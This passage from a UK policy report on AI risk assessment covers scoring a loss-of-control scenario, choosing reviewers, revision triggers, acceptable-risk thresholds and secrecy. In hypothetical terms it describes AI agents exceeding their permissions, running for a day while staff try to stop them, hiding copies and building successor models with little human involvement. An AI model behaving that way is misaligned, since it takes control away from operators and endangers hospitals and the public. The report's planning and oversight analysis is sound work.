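#### Why averaging fails

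Suppose an assessor asks ten experts how many people in the UK a serious loss of control would kill. Six say 100, and four say 20 million. The assessor could summarise these answers in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 100 deaths |
| Average of the impact scores (six 3s and four 5s) | 3.8, which rounds to 4, or 201–1,000 deaths |
| Geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude | About 13,000 deaths |
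| Ordinary mean | About 8 million deaths |

None of the experts expects anything close to the last three results. The averaged score may be the most misleading, because it looks like a sensible compromise. Officials who relied on it would prepare for several hundred deaths. Six of the experts think that is more than necessary, and the plan would be almost useless in the disaster that the other four fear.

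The assessor should first check whether the experts had the same event in mind. The six may have pictured something like the data-centre outage, while the four pictured systems that nobody could ever switch off. If so, they have described two scenarios, and the assessor can ask all ten to estimate the harm in each. If they still disagree about a scenario, the assessor should report the split, each side's reasons, and the evidence that would change their minds.

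### Four remedies

The government has a good reason to resist major changes to the scale. It wants preparations to stay proportionate, and uncapped scores could divert money to disasters that no council or hospital could usefully prepare for. Any remedy has to handle extreme outcomes better without making the register less useful for risks such as floods and power cuts.

#### A range in place of a point

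Officials could publish a range of impact scores instead of a single one. The register already has lines for uncertainty, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the impact of the digital outage ranges from moderate to catastrophic. The 2026 guide's chart appears to put the central score at 4. If the ten-day outage had the same range, planners would see that the cost might reach tens of billions. This is the easiest remedy, and an assessor could adopt it immediately.

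A range of impact scores that ends at 5 has the same ceiling as a single score of 5. Planners also need one figure when they order supplies, and each department could choose the end of the range that suits its budget. The range can be wrong, too. The 2017 register listed 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for pandemic influenza, but only "up to 100 fatalities" for other emerging infectious diseases, including new coronaviruses. By November 2021, COVID-19 had killed more than 166,000 people in the UK. That toll was within the influenza range, but COVID-19 belonged to the entry with the limit of 100.

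#### Two scenarios

A risk owner could write a planning case, for which responders prepare in detail, and an extreme case, which shows how much worse the same risk could become. Three former Government Chief Scientific Advisers told the House of Lords committee that a risk might need several scenarios, and the committee recommended them wherever a risk could take different forms. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023) also recommends a range of scenarios. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, the register has since included variations where different or additional planning is required.

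Loss of control warrants a separate scenario for the extreme case, because a ten-day outage calls for engineers and paper procedures, while an irreversible loss of control calls for limits on what AI systems may control. The extreme case would then have its own likelihood, so nobody would assign the chance of a ten-day outage to a permanent disaster.

But every extra scenario takes time to write, review and update, and the same committee complained that the NSRA was already too long and grew with each edition. Journalists would probably report the extreme case and ignore the planning case, while departments might treat the extreme case as an appendix that nobody has to act on. The extreme case would still score 5 for impact and perhaps 1 for likelihood, so it would sit in the same part of the matrix as before.

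#### An added top category

Adding a score of 6, for example for events that kill more than 100,000 people, would separate a pandemic from a disaster that just passes the current threshold, and would be easy to explain. For AI, a better definition of a 6 might be harm from which the country could not return to its previous condition, whatever the number of deaths. This would cover a permanent loss of political control.

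The new category would have no upper limit either, so it would only raise the level above which all risks get the same score. It would also group very different risks together. A pandemic from which the country recovers in a few years would get a 6 under the deaths rule and a 5 under the recovery rule, and officials would have to choose which rule mattered more. Every risk owner would need to recheck their scores, and comparisons with earlier editions would become harder. If only three or four risks ever qualified, a short list would serve the same purpose with much less disruption.

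#### A separate process for extreme risks

The House of Lords committee proposed that the main assessment concentrate on common consequences, with a smaller list of very high-consequence risks and risks that need specialised planning. It also recommended a 15-year assessment for the least likely and most significant risks. Officials working on the smaller list could judge reversibility, warning signs and opportunities for prevention without having to fit them into a score for emergency response. They could send the findings to ministers, regulators and AI developers, who can act on them.

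A risk left out of the main assessment may get less money and attention. After the government removed chronic risks from the register, it took about two years to publish its analysis of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone uses the science department's loss-of-control scenarios. If extreme risks were assessed separately, officials could also no longer compare them with ordinary ones on the same terms. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) counted the NSRA's single, consistent method among its strengths.

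#### Which to choose

For AI, it would work best to use two scenarios and put the extreme one on a separate list. The ten-day outage would stay in the ordinary assessment with an impact score of 4 and a range from 3 to 5. Hospitals and payment companies would use it for planning, and officials could compare it with other outages. The irreversible version would go on the short list, with a description of the harm in words and the range of expert opinion on its severity. Adding a top category as well would bring little benefit unless the government was already rescoring the whole register for some other reason.

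The same ministers should approve the separate list at the same time as the main assessment so that it isn't forgotten, and each entry should name a department responsible for prevention. The planning case should also refer to the extreme case, so that a hospital manager who reads about ten days without records knows that officials have considered something worse and which department is responsible for preventing it.

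## Reviewing and updating the scenario

People who did not write the ten-day outage scenario now have to test it, because those who did are unlikely to spot their own mistakes. Someone also has to keep it up to date, since AI will change a great deal before the next edition of the register.

### Who should challenge the draft

The expert panels that review each risk in the NSRA have independent chairs, according to the Cabinet Office. Panel review works for floods because hydrologists outside government can study the same river records as the department. For AI, the developers hold most of the evidence about how their models misbehave, and the intelligence agencies hold much of what officials know about attackers, so a panel of outside academics might have little evidence to check the draft scenario against.

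Developers largely decide how much outsiders can see. According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. In November Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The UK has no law requiring developers to give AISI access.

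Reviewers therefore need to come from several places, and each group brings its own bias.

| Reviewers | What they can check | Why they might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' current staff | How agents behave, and how quickly the company can suspend them | Their employer may want to avoid regulation, or to make its product sound powerful |
| Developers' former staff | Whether the company does what it claims | Their knowledge goes out of date, and some left after a dispute |
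| AISI and NCSC | Test results, incident reports and intelligence | AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access |
| Data-centre engineers and hospital managers | Spread, duration and the number of patients affected | They may overstate how well they would cope |
| Risk analysts from other fields | Whether the probabilities are consistent | They may know little about AI |

#### Vested interest

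A review panel can benefit from questioning former AI company staff first and then putting their evidence to the companies. MPs did this at a hearing in October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). They questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with AISI and senior officials. A review panel could do the same in private. Former staff would need protection if they broke confidentiality agreements, and the committee has since listed weak whistleblower protection as a gap in UK law.

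The chair should ask every reviewer, including those who seem to represent the public, to declare current and planned jobs. In September, in a letter published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford taking a senior role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person step back from particular decisions.

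It is better to have company staff supply and correct facts, but not score the scenario, than to exclude everyone with an interest, which would leave the panel short of knowledge. If a developer tells the panel that it can suspend an agent within an hour, the panel can ask for the records of the last time it suspended one. If the panel also needs company staff to estimate probabilities, the chair can calculate the median with and without their answers, and report both if they fall in different likelihood bands.

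#### Groupthink

Panel members with no financial interest can still agree too easily. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Whoever picks the panel can therefore largely determine its conclusions by choosing people from one side.

Influenza specialists could have spent years improving the hospital figures in the old pandemic scenario without asking whether the next pandemic would be influenza. Similarly, a panel of data-centre engineers probably wouldn't ask whether the ten-day outage would start in a data centre.

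Reviewers should write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's. The chair can then ask two of them to argue that the scenario is too mild and two to argue that it is too severe, whatever their own views. When the panel can't agree, the entry should include the minority's view and its reasons, since later events may prove the minority right.

### How quickly a scenario becomes outdated

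The government published editions of the NRR in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026, roughly 18 months apart. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will grow about 14-fold between editions. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, it would grow nearly fivefold. Risk does not grow at the same rate as task length, but a scenario about what agents do unsupervised could describe an earlier generation of technology for much of the time between editions.

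The 2026 register was less than five months old when AISI reported that two models had solved its hardest cyber range. The prime minister had just told MPs about the jump in AI-assisted attacks in November. He also said the "speed and nature" of a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI. Each of these events was a reason to recheck the register's cyber entries.

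The classified assessment may change faster than the public one. The Cabinet Office says it is "dynamically updating" its risk products, and its crisis directorate monitors risks continuously. But outsiders cannot see what prompts an update, and a busy risk owner may not notice that one is due.

### Triggers for revision

A trigger is an event that requires the risk owner to reopen the scenario. A useful trigger is specific enough that two officials would agree on whether it has happened. The triggers proposed below are for the ten-day outage. Their numbers come from the illustrative chain of probabilities, so an owner with better estimates would have to recalculate them.

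| Trigger | What the owner would change |
|---|---|
| **New class of incident:** an agent in ordinary commercial use interrupts a service that the public relies on | The initiating event and spread, using real details, and then the likelihood |
| **More incidents:** agents disrupt UK data centres seven or more times in a year | The likelihood score, from 3 to 4 |
| **Capability threshold:** in a realistic test, an agent keeps running for a day while trained staff try to stop it | The time to detection, the response and the chance that the operator fails |
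| **Failed safeguard:** operators fail to stop an agent within a day in more than one drill in six | The likelihood score, from 3 to 4, and the duration |
| **Changed dependence:** the largest operator turns out to serve far more or far fewer than 25 hospital trusts | The systems affected, deaths and cost |
| **AI building AI:** a developer reports that its systems produced a new model with little human involvement | The state of the technology, the time window and the separate entry for irreversible loss of control |
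| **Better defences:** operators show that they can run their sites without agents | The duration and the cost, which would probably fall |

With seven incidents a year instead of the two in the chain, the five-year chance of the outage rises from 1.5% to 5.1%, just inside the next band. Seven incidents would also be hard to attribute to chance, because a true rate of two a year would produce seven or more in less than 1% of years. A quiet year is much weaker evidence, because about 41% of years would have one incident or none at the same true rate. The owner should therefore not lower the score after a single quiet year.

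If operators have been reporting only a third of incidents, new rules that make reporting compulsory will triple the count without any change in the danger. Most of the extra reports will probably concern small incidents that staff stopped quickly, so the estimated chance of failing to stop an agent should fall as the count rises. An owner who updated only the count would raise the score by mistake.

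#### Acting before the proof

Some triggers for review have to rely on incomplete evidence. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes a warning from AISI's directors that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI "may only become available once it is already under way". If the owner waits for proof that AI is building better AI without people, the review will start too late to be useful. An earlier trigger could be a developer reporting that AI leads more than half of its research, or two developers reporting large rises in that share within six months.

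Early triggers cause false alarms, each of which takes a few weeks of officials' time. This is less harmful than planning from a badly outdated scenario, but officials who review the same entry every month without result will stop taking reviews seriously. It would help to give the entry's owner two weeks to decide whether the triggering event changes anything, usually in a one-page note, and three months to revise the entry if it does.

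Planners also need some stability, because a hospital cannot buy more equipment one quarter and return it the next. The owner could therefore update the likelihood whenever the evidence changes, but change the planning figures, such as ten days and 25 trusts, only when doing so would affect what hospitals buy or how they train. A full review once a year would catch gradual changes that don't set off a trigger.

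Reviewing the scenario also requires someone to receive the evidence. In March 2026, an MP asked how AISI systematically learns about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. The minister, Narayan, replied by describing AISI's work with developers and named no reporting channel. Earlier that month, Narayan had answered a February question about how the government coordinates preparation for loss of control by citing AISI's research and a research fund of up to £27 million. Until operators have to report incidents to a designated body, a risk owner may learn from the news that a trigger has occurred.

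### From scenario to preparation

The government announced its first measures aimed at agent incidents on 12 October 2026. Each corresponds to a weakness in the ten-day outage. The Cabinet Office described them as first steps, and the Prime Minister's Office set out further steps on 30 November.

| October measure | Weakness in the ten-day outage | Position after the 30 November announcement |
|---|---|---|
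| NCSC and AISI to work out how to respond to incidents involving agents | The operator takes 30 hours to identify the cause, and outside specialists only start arriving on day 3 | No response plan announced |
| Ways to identify and report near misses | Nobody knows how often agents exceed their permissions in UK data centres | No scheme announced, but the prime minister wants an international agreement that developers will report incidents quickly |
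| Possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules, including for loss of control | An operator might not have to report damage by its own agent | An amendment promised on a different matter, a review of whether the rules should cover government services |
| Support for AI verification, which checks claims about how developers built and tested a system | The operator relies on the developer's word about what the agent will do | AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami |

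The near-miss measure would improve the scenario most because it would supply the first number in the chain. The government still has to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would do the reporting. A useful scheme would also record whether a safeguard or luck ended each incident.

Most of the firm commitments since October concern attacks by people. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the prime minister ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December, and the Budget added £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Some of this would also help in an incident involving an AI agent, since the same engineers would rebuild the systems. But better protection against intruders would not stop an agent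 that the operator had installed.

The prime minister will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. It could decide who has the power to order an agent shut down, a question the October measures left open and no department can settle alone.

Hospitals and operators can start before any law passes. One ward could work on paper for a day and count how many test results arrived late. Managers would learn how many extra staff they need, and the risk owner would get evidence to check the illustrative guess of one extra death for every five days a trust is without records. The guess would look too high if the ward coped easily, but if it ran out of forms by the afternoon, ten days without records would look much worse than the scenario suggests.

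### Who decides what risk is acceptable

An assessor can estimate a 1.5% chance of the outage over five years, but somebody else has to decide whether that is too high. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, the first being the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It wants these defined, and wants the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws will work together to manage AI risks. The committee argued that the government must make such decisions, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers. It also found that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model, so nobody could currently enforce a threshold on a company that rejected it.

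The government normally has two months to respond to a committee, which here means until mid-January 2027. The closest it has come to a reply was on 30 November, when Andy Burnham answered Byrne with four principles: control at every level, transparency, independent verification (perhaps by experts working inside the AI companies) and AI as a force for good. Byrne welcomed them as similar to the committee's own, but none of them specifies how much risk is too much. Narayan didn't specify this either when he told companies in October not to release a system if they "cannot adequately control the risks", so each company still decides what counts as adequate.

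#### Thresholds set by companies

In the meantime, developers set their own thresholds. Their safety frameworks mostly define levels of capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches each level. To convert these levels into the register's scores, an assessor has to make a judgement like the one about novices and laboratory work.

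The companies can also define serious harm very differently from emergency planners. OpenAI's April 2025 framework counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The ten-day outage, with 60 deaths and a cost of £3 billion, would fall far below both thresholds. A developer could therefore follow such a framework and still sell an agent capable of causing the outage.

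The EU's Code of Practice also leaves the numbers to the developers that sign it, who define their own tiers of risk, mainly in terms of capability, and explain how they use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code is more specific about who is responsible for the decision. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, analyses the duty to allocate four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that it works. Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

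A UK assessor can use this structure now by asking a developer to say who holds each responsibility. The person who provides assurance is the best one to ask about safeguards, because the risk owner has more reason to defend them.

#### What a public threshold would change

Suppose ministers decided that the five-year chance of the outage must not exceed 0.5%, a third of the current 1.5% estimate. The chain would show how to reach that limit. Operators could raise their chance of stopping a rogue agent within a day from 95% to about 98.3%. Hospitals could achieve the same reduction by spreading their records among more suppliers, if that cut the chance of one failure reaching many of them by two-thirds.

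The objection is that the estimate, which could be anything from 0.19% to 11%, is too uncertain to support a limit, because the same operator could pass or fail depending on whose figures the regulator used. Ministers could avoid this by setting limits on things that inspectors can measure, such as how quickly an operator stops an agent in a drill or how many hospital trusts depend on one operator. Ministers could then use the estimate to help choose the limits, and companies would not have to argue about it in court.

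### Secrecy and scrutiny

The government has good reasons to keep part of an AI scenario secret. A detailed account of which data centres hold hospital records would help an attacker, even if the scenario doesn't involve one. Companies will share embarrassing test results more readily if they expect officials to keep them confidential. A further reason is specific to AI: developers train models on public text, so a published description of how engineers would hunt for hidden copies of an agent could end up in a later model's training data.

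But secrecy also hides mistakes. In April 2026, Berry (2026) and three other MPs wrote to the government and two committee chairs about a threat they could not find in the register: a foreign state using its laws to make a technology supplier cut off or disrupt a service the UK depends on. They argued that this threat needs its own preparations, since a backup system is no use if it comes from the same country as the system that failed. They could make this argument only because the register is public. The ten-day outage scenario has a similar weakness if the hospitals' backup supplier uses the same AI agent.

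The MPs also asked the government to publish its full analysis of the chronic technology risks, including AI. They accepted that parts might need to stay secret but opposed keeping all of it secret. They thought the published summaries gave little idea of the planned mitigations or how well they would work.

Parliament can examine some material that the public cannot, but access is slow. In September, a committee complained in a letter on the UK Parliament website that its request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away.

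For the ten-day outage, the government could safely publish the scenario's narrative, the likelihood band, the impact scores, the reasons for them and the triggers. It could withhold the names of operators, the technical weaknesses and the companies' test results. A small group with security clearance and no financial interest in AI should see the full version and state publicly whether the secret evidence supports the published scores. A member of the group should also check each redaction, so that merely embarrassing information is not withheld as "commercially sensitive".

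### Signs of a badly made scenario

A reviewer with an hour to spare can look for these faults:

- The scenario has no date for the state of the technology, or the date has passed.
- It begins with a condition such as "AI escapes human control", and nobody can say what happens on the first day.
- Every field has its worst possible value.
- The likelihood is for a milder event than the one in the impact score.
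- The owner has raised a score "because of AI" without checking whether the old score already allowed for it.
- The first repair works, or the response depends on a team that does not exist yet.
- All the harm comes from one figure, and nobody knows where the figure came from.
- Somebody chose the plausibility cutoff after seeing the estimates.
- A single average conceals two groups of experts who disagree completely.
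- Every reviewer works on AI, or every reviewer works for the government.
- The main evidence is a company's statement about its own product, and nobody independent has checked it.
- A hospital manager could read the whole entry without finding a number to plan for.
- The owner cannot name any evidence that would lower the score.
- The entry has no named owner, no triggers and no date for its next review.
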